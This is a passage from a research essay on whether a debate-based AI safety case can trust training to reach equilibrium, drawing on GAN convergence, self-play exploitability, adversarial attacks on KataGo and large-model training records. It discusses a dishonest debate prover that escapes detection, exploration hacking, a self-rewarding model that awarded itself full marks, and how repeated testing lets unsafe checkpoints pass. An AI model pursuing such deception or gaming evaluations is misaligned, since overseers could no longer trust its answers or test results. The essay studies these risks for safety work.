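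The table was a poor guide to what works. WGAN-GP gets two noes because its discriminator keeps a slope even when the generator is perfect, yet people used it widely and successfully. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and leave the explanation to future research. In their own tests on simple two-dimensional data, R1 and R2 did only slightly better than WGAN-GP or no penalty at all. The penalties mattered more on large image datasets, where training without one quickly led to mode collapse and adding R1 made training stable, even for faces at 1024×1024 pixels.

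R1 can also fail despite its proof. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) trained small GANs on StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image, each made of three handwritten digits. With R1 alone, training diverged early, and no penalty strength from 0.1 to 100 helped. This is probably because the theorem assumes that training starts near the equilibrium. Early in training, the fake images look nothing like the real ones, so a penalty on real images hardly restrains the discriminator on fake ones. Adding R2 made training stable.

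The theorem also leaves open how small the steps have to be. *Local Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Becker, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) gives sufficient limits for a mathematically simpler kind of discriminator, which responds to each data point within a width $\sigma$. If the regularisation has strength $\lambda$, it is enough for the discriminator's step size to be below $2/\lambda$ and the generator's below $\lambda\sigma^2$, as long as the generator puts less weight on each real point than the data do. With a width of 1, cutting the regularisation from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore lowers the bound on the generator's step size from 0.1 to 0.01. This result again applies only near the equilibrium and doesn't cover how a run gets there.

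### Where trained GANs end up

One can test for a Nash equilibrium by freezing one player and training the other for longer. If the pair is at an equilibrium, the second player can't improve. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, ran this test on three standard GANs, including WGAN-GP, using handwritten digits and celebrity faces. They trained each GAN for 200,000 generator updates, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. In all six experiments the generator's loss fell rapidly, so the pair had not been at an equilibrium. The images also deteriorated badly, because the discriminator's feedback was useful only while the discriminator kept learning.

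Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan (2021), in *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap*, got the same result on CIFAR-10 and also measured the curvature of the generator's loss. At a local Nash equilibrium, this loss can't curve downwards in any direction. But its Hessian had both positive and negative eigenvalues even though the images were good, so the generator was at a saddle point, where moving in some directions would still lower its loss.

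*A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Berard, Gidel and colleagues, 2019) explains how training can settle at a saddle by comparing it to a ball on a rotating saddle. If the saddle is still, the ball rolls off the low side. If it rotates fast enough, the low side becomes the high side before the ball gets away, and the ball stays in the middle. In a GAN, the discriminator's adaptation acts as the rotation, reversing the slope when the generator starts to move downhill.

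Berard and colleagues found this pattern in real GANs as well. With two losses, on a toy problem, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the generator was always at a saddle of its own loss, never a minimum. Both players' gradients were small, and the parameters circled around these points, as expected from the Dirac-GAN. Most of the points were stable when both players moved, but in at least one case the point was unstable and the images were about as good. They looked at the best-performing parameters from each run, so this is evidence about successful GANs rather than typical ones.

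The first premise of the argument from successful runs, that what settled is what the claim is about, is questionable here. GANs did produce good images, but the original theory also said that at equilibrium the generator reproduces the entire data distribution, and good images don't show that. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a generator can look good to a discriminator too weak to detect the missing kinds of image. On StackedMNIST, according to figures that Huang and colleagues collected, an early GAN called DCGAN produced only 99 of the 1,000 kinds, WGAN-GP produced 959, and the much more advanced StyleGAN2 produced 940. Somebody looking through a few dozen samples from StyleGAN2 would be unlikely to notice that 60 kinds never appear. Researchers could count them because a digit classifier can label every sample.

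### Was Nash equilibrium the wrong target?

One reply is that good GANs shouldn't be expected to reach a Nash equilibrium, and that this is a fault in the theory rather than in the GANs. Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that some GAN games don't have one. Suppose the data are numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and the generator can only produce bell curves with a standard deviation of up to 1. The generator closest to the data has a standard deviation of 1 and the same centre. Since the data are more spread out, the best discriminator against it rates numbers far from the centre as more real. The generator can then gain by shifting all its output far to one side, the discriminator has to change in turn, and no pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

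Many real GANs may also lack an equilibrium, because regularisation stops the generator from matching the data exactly. An equilibrium can still exist under such a restriction, though, as it does when the generator can only produce curves that are too wide instead of too narrow.

Nash equilibrium compares the generator's options against a discriminator that stands still, whereas in training the discriminator responds. A Stackelberg equilibrium takes this into account. The generator moves first and the discriminator then plays its best response, so in the bell-curve example the generator gains nothing by shifting to one side. Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a compromise called proximal equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of a modified game:

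$$V^{\lambda}(D,G)=\max_{D'}\; V(D',G)-\lambda\,\|D'-D\|^2$$

In a proximal equilibrium, the discriminator may respond by moving from $D$ to $D'$, but it incurs a penalty for the distance, weighted by $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is very large, the discriminator can't move, which gives back the Nash equilibrium. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, it can respond freely, which gives the Stackelberg equilibrium. For Wasserstein GANs (the family that WGAN belongs to), they proved that the generator closest to the data is part of a proximal equilibrium.

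Sidheekh and colleagues turned this into a way to monitor training. Their proximal duality gap measures how much the players could still gain in the modified game, and it is zero at a proximal equilibrium. This is useful because a GAN's ordinary loss curves are hard to interpret. In one run that converged, for example, the discriminator's loss went up. Berard and colleagues suggest that a weaker condition, a stable stationary point, may be all that a good generator needs.

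For images, this reply is probably right, because the new concepts fit trained GANs better and users care about the images anyway. The same reply would be harder to defend for debate. If debate training settled at a stable saddle, the theorem in the safety case wouldn't apply, and someone would have to prove that debaters also answer honestly there.

The freezing experiments are also relevant to the frozen-prover check for exploration hacking in debate. In a test like this, a single improvement is enough to rule out an equilibrium, and the test ruled one out for six GANs that had trained successfully by ordinary standards. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because another optimiser or a longer search might still find an improvement.

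### R3GAN and later results

The most successful use of convergence theory in this field is R3GAN, which Huang and colleagues built in 2025. Its loss scores each fake image relative to a real one. Under the original loss, a generator can do well by moving all its images just past a single boundary between real and fake, which encourages mode collapse. Comparing pairs creates a boundary near every real image. Earlier researchers had proved that this loss has no local minima where the generator leaves out part of the data, but gradient descent can still fail to find the global minimum. Huang and colleagues proved that it doesn't always converge without a penalty, but that it converges locally with the R1 or R2 penalty.

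On StackedMNIST, the original loss with both penalties produced 693 of the 1,000 kinds of image, and the new loss produced all of them. The stable loss also let the team drop a long list of tricks and use a more modern network. On a standard dataset of faces, the resulting model, R3GAN, had an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. A model can have a good FID and still lack variety. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL had a slightly better FID than R3GAN (1.85 against 1.96) but a lower recall (0.47 against 0.57), meaning that it covered less of the variety in the real images.

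The theory helped here, but relying on it alone would have been a mistake. An experiment showed that R2 was needed as well as R1, although the local theorem implied that R1 would be enough.

General theory has moved slowly since 2018. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, still gives noise and zero-centred penalties as the two ways to ensure local convergence. In *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments*, Bond and Doğan (2026) studied training away from the equilibrium, but in a much simpler GAN with a linear generator and a quadratic discriminator. When the data have very many dimensions, training closely follows a path that they can calculate in advance. If the generator underestimates the strength of the features in the data, even a perfect solution can become unstable, and training may settle on one that is only partly right.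 The discriminator responds only to averages of squares and products, so it can't distinguish a coin flip between −1 and 1 from a bell curve with the same variance. Bond and Doğan offer their findings only as hypotheses about deep GANs.

GANs had often scaled less well than diffusion models, which usually build up an image over many steps, but *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) describes GANs based on transformers, the architecture behind language models, as competitive at generating images in one step. In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) used an approximate version of the R3GAN loss and found that larger models often diverged with settings that had worked for smaller ones. At the same learning rate, a wider network's output changes more with each training step. They therefore made the learning rate inversely proportional to the width, and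 all four model sizes trained reliably. The largest reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet at 256×256 pixels, against 3.43 for MeanFlow, a one-step relative of diffusion models. The divergence is consistent with the local theorem, which requires a small enough learning rate but gives no value for it, so nobody could have used the theorem to predict which of the larger models would diverge.

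## Self-play: strong players that are not at equilibrium

A GAN that misses its equilibrium can still make good images. Self-play, in which a program learns a game by playing against itself, can also produce excellent players that are not at equilibrium. This is fine for winning tournaments but a problem for a safety argument, because a record of wins covers only the opponents a player has faced, while an equilibrium limits what any opponent can do, including new ones.

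The debate safety case depends on that limit. Its theory shows that some estimator can keep a dishonest prover's payoff low, which deters dishonesty. But an estimator trained by self-play may have learned to handle only the arguments its own prover used, and a prover with a different dishonest strategy could then win.

### Exploitability

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define the exploitability of a pair of strategies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ as

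$$\text{expl}(\pi)=\frac{\max_{\pi_1'}J(\pi_1',\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'}J(\pi_1,\pi_2')}{2}$$

where $J$ is player 1's average payoff in a zero-sum game. The first term is the most that anyone could win as player 1 against $\pi_2$. The second is what $\pi_1$ gets against the worst possible opponent. Half the difference is what a worst-case opponent wins per game if it plays each side half of the time, and it is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium. This works for unfair games too. In one small version of the board game Hex, the first player can always win, so at equilibrium both terms are 1 and the difference is still zero.

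For rock-paper-scissors, count a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and suppose both players use the same strategy.

| Strategy | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | Always paper | 1 |
| 40% rock, 30% paper, 30% scissors | Always paper | 0.1 |
| A third each | Anything | 0 |

In the middle row, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of games and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 per game. The equilibrium strategy in the last row can't lose on average, but it only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. Exploitability therefore measures protection against the worst case, and other strategies may win more against weak opponents. Rudolph and colleagues note that in complex games, players with low exploitability also tend to win reliably. It is much less certain that players who win reliably have low exploitability.

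### Guarantees for small games

The simplest form of self-play trains both sides at once with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it can fail completely. Q-learning ends up choosing the single action with the highest estimated value, so in rock-paper-scissors it stays maximally exploitable however long it trains. Policy gradient methods can learn to randomise, but their strategies generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically instead of approaching an equilibrium, according to a 2019 result that Rudolph and colleagues cite. The outward spiral of the Dirac-GAN is a simple example.

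Three older methods do have guarantees. In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each player responds to the average of all the opponent's past moves. Suppose two programs start with rock and switch to the new move whenever two moves are equally good. They play rock once, paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times and paper three times, for a total of four rocks, five papers and three scissors each in 12 rounds. The exploitability of this average is 1/12, or about 0.08, and it keeps shrinking as they play on, although each move remains predictable.

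Double oracle keeps a list of strategies. At each step, it finds the equilibrium of the smaller game in which players may choose only from the list, then adds the best response to that equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, if the list starts with rock, the first addition is paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play only paper, so the next addition is scissors. With all three on the list, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no response beats it, so the method stops. In larger games, the list can get extremely long before the method stops.

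Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) is the standard method for games with hidden information, such as poker. A player's regret is how much more it would have won by using the best fixed strategy from the start. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, give the link to equilibrium. If the players have total regrets $R_1$ and $R_2$ after $T$ games, their average strategies form an approximate equilibrium with

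$$\epsilon=\frac{R_1+R_2}{T}$$

For example, if each player has a total regret of 100 after 10,000 games, the two could together gain at most 0.02 per game by switching from their average strategies. CFR keeps total regret low by reducing regret separately at each information state, meaning everything a player knows when it has to move.

A method that is guaranteed to converge can still converge slowly. Rudolph and colleagues ran table-based versions of these methods on small board games with hidden moves. After 512 rounds, fictitious play still had an exploitability of 0.10 to 0.29 in three of the games, while the best versions of CFR were below 0.001 in all of them.

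The methods are harder to use when a neural network replaces the table. Fictitious play and double oracle need a new best response every round, and finding each one is a reinforcement learning problem in itself. CFR's estimates can become very noisy. The guarantees for all three also apply to an average or mixture of strategies, and training one network to imitate that average introduces more errors.

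### Seven thousand training runs

Researchers spent about a decade adapting the guaranteed methods to neural networks, mostly because they believed ordinary policy gradients don't work in games with hidden information. Rudolph and colleagues suspected otherwise. A newer policy gradient method, magnetic mirror descent (MMD), had done well in such games. It raises the expected payoff, keeps the policy somewhat random and limits the size of each update. PPO does all three in slightly different ways, so Rudolph and colleagues expected PPO to do about as well with the right settings.

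To test this, Rudolph and colleagues needed games large enough to be interesting but small enough to measure exploitability exactly. Earlier researchers had mostly measured it on tiny games, such as a poker variant with 936 information states. For larger games, they had programs play each other, but those results are hard to interpret when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability in under two minutes for five games with 6 to 27 million information states. One is a version of liar's dice, and the other four are tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex with the opponent's moves hidden, each under two rules for what happens when a player picks an occupied cell.

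The team compared seven algorithms. NFSP is based on fictitious play, PSRO on double oracle, and ESCHER on CFR. PPO, its relative PPG, and MMD are generic policy gradient methods. R-NaD is a more specialised policy gradient method from the research behind DeepNash, a 2022 program for the board game Stratego.

In the tuning stage, every algorithm played every game with 50 settings and three random seeds per setting, which makes 5,250 runs of 10 million steps each. The best result among 50 settings will be partly due to luck, so the team reran the top five settings for each algorithm and game with ten new seeds per setting. That added 1,750 runs, and the paper includes the results of all 7,000.

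None of the methods derived from algorithms with formal guarantees beat the generic policy gradient methods. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. PSRO was mostly uncompetitive too, although in one version of Hex some of its settings found an equilibrium with some seeds but not others. In the four board games, half of PSRO's settings ended with exploitability close to 1, meaning a worst-case opponent would win nearly every game. NFSP and R-NaD matched the policy gradient methods in a few cases but usually did worse. PPO, PPG and MMD were about equally good, and matches between the trained players gave a similar ranking.

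The study also suggests why PPO had a bad reputation. The bonus for random play worked best between 0.05 and 0.2, but popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default, so earlier comparisons may have used poor settings. Reported failures, like reported successes, can mislead if nobody checks how the runs were set up.

These results favour judging algorithms by experience rather than by the theory they came from, but the winners were still some way from equilibrium. In a check of the team's code, MMD had an exploitability of about 0.14 in hidden tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in a version of hidden Hex. If no games are drawn, 0.20 means a worst-case opponent wins 60% of them. The best table-based solvers reached 0.0004 and 0.0006, so MMD was over 300 times as exploitable in both games.

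Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. Four of the five games are similar, and the study covers only one descendant of each method with formal guarantees, although double oracle alone has many. Exploitability still seemed to be falling after 10 million steps, and the other methods might do better with longer training or with settings outside the tested range. The researchers had also predicted the result and did the tuning themselves, so they published every setting. The study is good evidence against dismissing PPO, but weaker evidence that PPO is the best choice in general.

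A partial theory now exists for policy gradients. Liu and colleagues proved that their method, QFR, converges in self-play in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. The guarantee covers the best iterate, so at least one policy produced during training comes close to equilibrium, but the last one may not. The equilibrium is also that of a modified game, which rewards randomness and forces some exploration. A developer could check every saved policy and keep the best if the game is small enough to measure distance from equilibrium exactly, but the theorem doesn't help find that policy in a large game.

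Policy gradients also seem to work well at larger scale, at least against people. According to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), the Stratego program Ataraxos beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer 15–1 with four draws. It had learned from 163 million games against itself by reinforcing the moves that led to wins. The match shows that Ataraxos is very strong, but it doesn't establish how well a specially trained opponent could do against it, and Stratego is far too large to compute exploitability exactly.

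### A weak program that beats a superhuman one

Strong Go programs seemed likely to be hard to exploit. Go has no hidden information, so good play doesn't require randomness, and some researchers had argued that in such games, once both players are skilled, the stronger one will nearly always win. Self-play should also expose any weakness that is easy to find, because a program that plays itself millions of times is rewarded for exploiting its own mistakes.

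Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary could see the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not the network's parameters. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

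When KataGo played without looking ahead, the adversary won all 1,048 games. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, the adversary won 95.7% of games. At 10 million positions per move, the adversary still won 72%. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges certain large ring-shaped groups of stones. Since KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat amateurs, who beats whom in Go can form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

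Nobody can compute KataGo's exact exploitability, because Go has about $10^{172}$ positions, but any opponent that beats KataGo gives a lower bound on it. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and each player takes each colour equally often, an opponent's win rate of 95.7% is an average payoff of 0.91. KataGo's exploitability at that setting was therefore at least 0.91 out of a possible 1, even though KataGo played far better than any human.

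This weakness has not been easy to fix, even though it is so specific. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training a new adversary against each improved program.

| Defence | New adversary's wins at 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers add positions from known attacks to its training (version of May 2024) | 56% |
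| Nine rounds of alternately training an adversary and the defender | 42% |
| A transformer instead of the usual image-style network | 78% |

Defending against a fixed attack took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, each defender learned to beat the adversary it trained against. The team ended each round of defence when the defender's win rate stopped rising, so by the usual standard, training had converged every time. The final defender beat all eight earlier adversaries but lost 42% of its games against the ninth, which used about a quarter as much computation as the defender.

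A failed attack could also be misleading. Three of the defenders in this experiment looked fairly robust because the adversaries trained against them won few games, but the ninth adversary later beat all three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these defenders were no safer than the others and that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. The frozen-prover check for exploration hacking could be misleading in the same way.

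More computation per move helped KataGo in some cases. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research, one adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, but 27% when it examined 65,536. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the old one. In a comment on the online version of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer also described two of them as the same type of attack. A person who understands the trick can handle all these variations about equally easily, but the networks seem to learn each one separately.

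In ordinary play, KataGo is still stronger than any human. The top-ranked professional, Shin Jin-seo, won a three-game match against it 2–1 in July 2026 (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026), but he had a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). A month later the former world number one Ke Jie said on a livestream that a person can beat the best programs by pretending to be hopeless at Go, even after giving them a nine-stone head start (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). This is one player's remark, with no win rate, but it suggests that the weakness has survived.

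Since changing the type of network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself. A program that plays only against an equally strong copy of itself may never explore the unusual positions where it makes mistakes. They suggest trying methods such as PSRO or DeepNash, which are supposed to find and remove exploitable strategies during training. In Rudolph's games, however, PSRO and a relative of DeepNash were usually more exploitable than PPO. Go may be different, but for now the hope that these methods will help there is based on theory.

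### The theorem for prover-estimator debate

Debate training is self-play with arguments instead of moves. The first half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem guarantees that an honest prover can secure a minimum payoff against any estimator if the question has an argument that meets two conditions: the prover can answer every step correctly, and small errors in the subclaims' probabilities would barely change the conclusion. The second half is the existence result from the safety case, which limits a dishonest prover's payoff.

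Together they imply that a prover does best by answering most questions correctly, as long as the estimator responds about as well as it can. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover moving first. The result holds on average over questions, so some answers can be wrong. It also requires arguments that are stable in the sense above. One way to get them is to support each claim with many independent pieces of evidence, but the protocol can't check their independence, so someone has to establish it separately.

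The rewards rise from round to round because an honest prover may lose several rounds to an estimator that lies consistently, and the final round, which the human judge decides, has to outweigh all those losses. If the stakes grow tenfold per round, the reward for the answer itself in a three-round debate is a thousandth of what is at stake in the last round. The proof relies on these rising rewards, but they may also make the curve of total reward a poor indicator of whether the answers are right.

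Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that developers can tell from the prover's average payoff whether training has succeeded, because the payoff stays below a known threshold when good arguments are not available. This check would be useful because nobody would need to know the correct answers, but it only works if the estimator is close to its best response. Against a weak estimator, a dishonest prover can get a high payoff too, just as a weak Go player can achieve a high win rate against KataGo. They leave reaching the equilibrium to standard methods for zero-sum games.

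### The first training experiment

Guan and Hou were the first to train language models on the whole protocol. Both debaters started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which is tiny by current standards. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a certain answer was correct. At the end, a much stronger language model judged the last subclaim several times, and the majority verdict decided the debate.

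Training updated the estimator after every batch of debates to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts. The prover was updated after every fifth batch, using GRPO with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training lasted up to 100 batches, so the prover had at most 20 rounds of updates.

Hardly anything improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its probabilities didn't become reliably better. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its policy barely changed from the original model. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear progress either, although the 8-billion run took four days for 120 batches. In a comparison run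 without training, a few perfect scores came from cases where the estimator had failed to give a valid probability.

The prover in Guan and Hou's experiments stayed almost identical to its starting point, so it had hardly learned anything. This supports a weaker conclusion than theirs, which is that the agents settled on degenerate strategies and that the failure is structural rather than due to a lack of scale. They also list the small models and shallow debates among the likely reasons, and they didn't test whether a dishonest prover could hide a flaw, which is the problem the protocol is meant to solve.

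The training also differed from the theorem's game, in which the estimator's reward is the exact opposite of the prover's. In the experiment, the estimator learned directly from verdicts on the subclaims, which overseers of a superhuman research agent would not have for most subclaims. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence about larger models. It does show that a game with a good equilibrium in theory can give a weak learner very little signal for improving, though a stronger model might cope much better.

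The experiment is also a small test of the convergence evidence that the debate sketch requires, which is diminishing returns and outputs that look roughly reasonable. Judged only by its flat reward curve, the run would have passed, and it would have failed on its outputs only because the subclaims were obviously incoherent. A more capable prover would write fluent arguments whether or not it had reached the equilibrium.

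### What direct measurement could settle

Each of the three results came from measuring the property that mattered. Computing exact exploitability showed that PPO was a better choice than methods with stronger theoretical support. Training an adversary against KataGo showed that it was far from equilibrium, which no number of wins against professionals could have revealed. The debate experiment used questions with known answers, so accuracy as well as reward showed the lack of learning.

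For the research agent in the debate sketch, exact computation is infeasible and there is no answer key. A developer could still train a new prover against the frozen estimator, as in the tests on GANs, and a higher payoff would rule out an equilibrium even if nobody knows which answers were true. In the earlier example with a depth of 3, however, the theorem allowed a gain of only about 0.00004. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.5, reducing the sampling error to that size would take over 150 million debates, and the result would still cover only the adversaries someone had trained.

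## Whether past training runs represent the next one

A developer who can't run 150 million test debates will probably rely on earlier training runs instead, most of which went well. The argument from successful runs then also requires that the runs people know about are a fair sample (premise 2), that the next run resembles them (premise 3), and that the trained system doesn't influence how its own training looks (premise 4).

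### Seeds and missing runs

A random seed is a number that fixes the random parts of a training run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. In 2017 Peter Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. Papers at the time often reported five runs or fewer, and some averaged only their best runs.

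Academic practice has improved since then. The study of hidden-information games reran its best settings with new seeds. *FlowEval* (2026), which examines how much robot-control models need to adapt to new tasks, lists its collapsed runs in a table. One model, GR00T-N1.5, collapsed in 5 of 17 runs when trained on 500 demonstrations. The main analysis leaves that condition out, so someone who read only the main results would overestimate the method's stability. The next version, GR00T-N1.6, had no collapses in 51 runs, so the earlier record overstated the new model's risk of collapse.

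The largest runs have no such statistics. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks. Very few organizations could afford to repeat a run of that size with ten seeds.

Random seeds matter most where the reward leaves behaviour undetermined. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small language model on questions about itself and let it score its own answers from 0 to 9, without giving it any criteria. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. Some ended with a model that claimed human-like feelings, one with a Party loyalist, and one with a model that declared its answer worth full marks. Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and a judge's verdict constrains a debater far more than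 these scores constrained the model. But a verdict also leaves a lot undetermined, such as what the debater does on questions that training never covered.

### Rescued runs

Large runs often finish only because engineers step in. Google's PaLM team reported in 2022 that the loss of its largest model spiked about 20 times. Each time, the engineers went back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) from about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches. The same batches caused no spike when the team trained on them from a different checkpoint, so the data alone didn't cause the spikes. Meta's OPT-175B, from the same year, needed at least 35 manual restarts in two months, largely because of hardware failures. When its loss diverged, the team also lowered the learning rate and went back to an earlier checkpoint.

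The most detailed recent record comes from *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models. Engineers rolled back training 40 times for the largest model, which has 375 billion parameters. In the first phase of its training, the loss spiked 83 times on the path that led to the final model and 184 times on branches the team later discarded. A plot of the final model's loss curve would therefore leave out 69% of the spikes from that phase.

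Near step 199,555 of that run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. An automatic monitor restarted training from step 199,500, and the loss spiked again in five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538. Going back to step 196,000 solved this, but about a thousand steps later the run got stuck again. It restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times before a rollback to an earlier one got it past that point.

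Other teams have had much smoother runs. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that its V3 model needed no rollbacks, and Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a much smaller model, for Tamil, that trained for 148 hours with no restarts. Some causes of spikes are also easy to remove once found. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traced two early spikes to text with almost no variety, such as a single token repeated thousands of times, and the team filtered it out.

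Loss spikes may not matter much if training recovers. *BioMatrix* (2026), a report on models for biology, says the loss returned to its earlier path after every spike without intervention. It also compares checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike on data held back from training, and finds no meaningful damage.

One can defend the fair-sample premise by counting whole projects instead of individual runs. Nobody proposes to train a frontier model unsupervised, so the method that needs a track record is the whole supervised procedure, including the tuning and the rollbacks. By that count, K2-Horizon is six finished models out of six. This is a good defence, but it makes the sample much smaller, and the count also has to include abandoned projects, which outsiders rarely hear about.

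It also requires the supervisors to notice trouble. In the 375-billion run, the gradient norm gave almost no warning of a spike until the last ten steps, when its rise may already have been part of the spike. Verma is more optimistic about reinforcement learning and writes that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward breaks. The best sign is entropy, which falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05 when a model is about to lose variety in its outputs.

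All these alarms detect failures that eventually show up in the loss or the reward. If a debate run settled on a dishonest strategy with a good payoff, the engineers would have no reason to roll it back.

### Choosing a checkpoint by its test results

Supervision can also weaken the safety tests. If a developer runs the same tests on many checkpoints, adjusts training whenever a checkpoint fails, and releases the first one that passes, the released model is certain to have passed, whether or not it is safe.

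Suppose an unsafe checkpoint passes a test 10% of the time and a safe one passes 95% of the time. If the developer tests a single checkpoint, a pass is 9.5 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one, which is fairly strong evidence. If the developer tests up to 20 checkpoints and keeps the first that passes, a run with only unsafe checkpoints still produces a pass 88% of the time, so a pass is only 1.14 times as likely from a safe run. These figures assume that the results are independent. Neighbouring checkpoints are very similar, so picking among them usually has a smaller effect. Training on the failures can make things worse, because a model may learn the test cases without behaving better elsewhere.

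A developer can address this by keeping some tests back until the end, but that works only once. If the model fails, the developer will presumably fix the problem and test again, and from then on the test is part of how the model is selected. Testers who keep inventing new attacks help, but the developer has still selected the surviving model for resisting those particular testers.

The frozen-prover check for debate has the same weakness if a developer resumes training whenever the check finds a better strategy and stops the first time it finds none.

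### Predicting large runs from small ones

The claim that past runs represent the next one is easiest to defend for training loss. *K2-Horizon* compares four models with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, and finds that their loss curves nearly coincide when each is divided by its final value. The division guarantees only that the curves match at the end. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Its predictions of coding ability were also mostly good, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems.

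Similar predictions now exist for reinforcement learning. In 2025, Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madan and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments and fitted S-shaped curves to the scores:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the score before training, $A$ is the ceiling, $C$ is the compute used so far, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. With $B=1$, a model that starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and gets half of its gain in 10,000 GPU-hours would reach 53% after 50,000 GPU-hours and 56% after 100,000. In the real experiment, a curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run predicted the second half well. Repeated runs gave ceilings that agreed to within about two percentage points. Some methods that led early had lower ceilings, so someone choosing from a small experiment without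 a fitted curve could have picked the wrong one.

Two percentage points is excellent for planning a training run, but it is 500 times the gain the debate theorem allowed in the earlier example.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* predicts the parameters themselves. Across 13 language models and 10 algorithms, part of the change that training makes to the parameters grows linearly, so one can extrapolate the final update from a short early stretch of training. The extrapolated models keep over 96% of the reasoning performance. But the test was of reasoning, and a trait that matters for safety could depend on the part of the change that the extrapolation misses.

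Stability has been harder to predict than scores. In K2-Horizon, the models with 32 and 36 billion parameters needed at most 1.2 rollbacks per 100,000 steps, while the largest needed 13.8 in its first phase. Larger networks also had soft divergence more often on Atari, but size isn't the whole explanation, because K2-Horizon's 7-billion-parameter model needed 3.9 rollbacks per 100,000 steps. The previous generation, K2-V2, was also a poor guide to when spikes would occur. The vast majority of its spikes came in the first 40% of training, but only about half did in the most similar new model. The team suspects that this is because the new schedule keeps the learning rate at its peak throughout.

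The next run may also never level off. Beam's abilities kept improving as its developers added more reinforcement learning, with no sign of a plateau. By the debate sketch's standard, which requires diminishing returns, that run hadn't converged.

### Late changes behind a flat curve

A network can keep learning after its training curve goes flat. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic tables, such as division modulo 97, with some of the entries held back. The networks got nearly every training entry right within 1,000 steps, so the training curve was almost flat for over 99% of the run. They hardly improved on the held-back entries for 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to get nearly all of them right.

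This delayed generalisation, which researchers call grokking, is less mysterious than it first seemed. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a similar network and found that the general solution had been forming gradually during the flat stretch. That progress could be measured, but only by someone who already knew what to look for inside the network.

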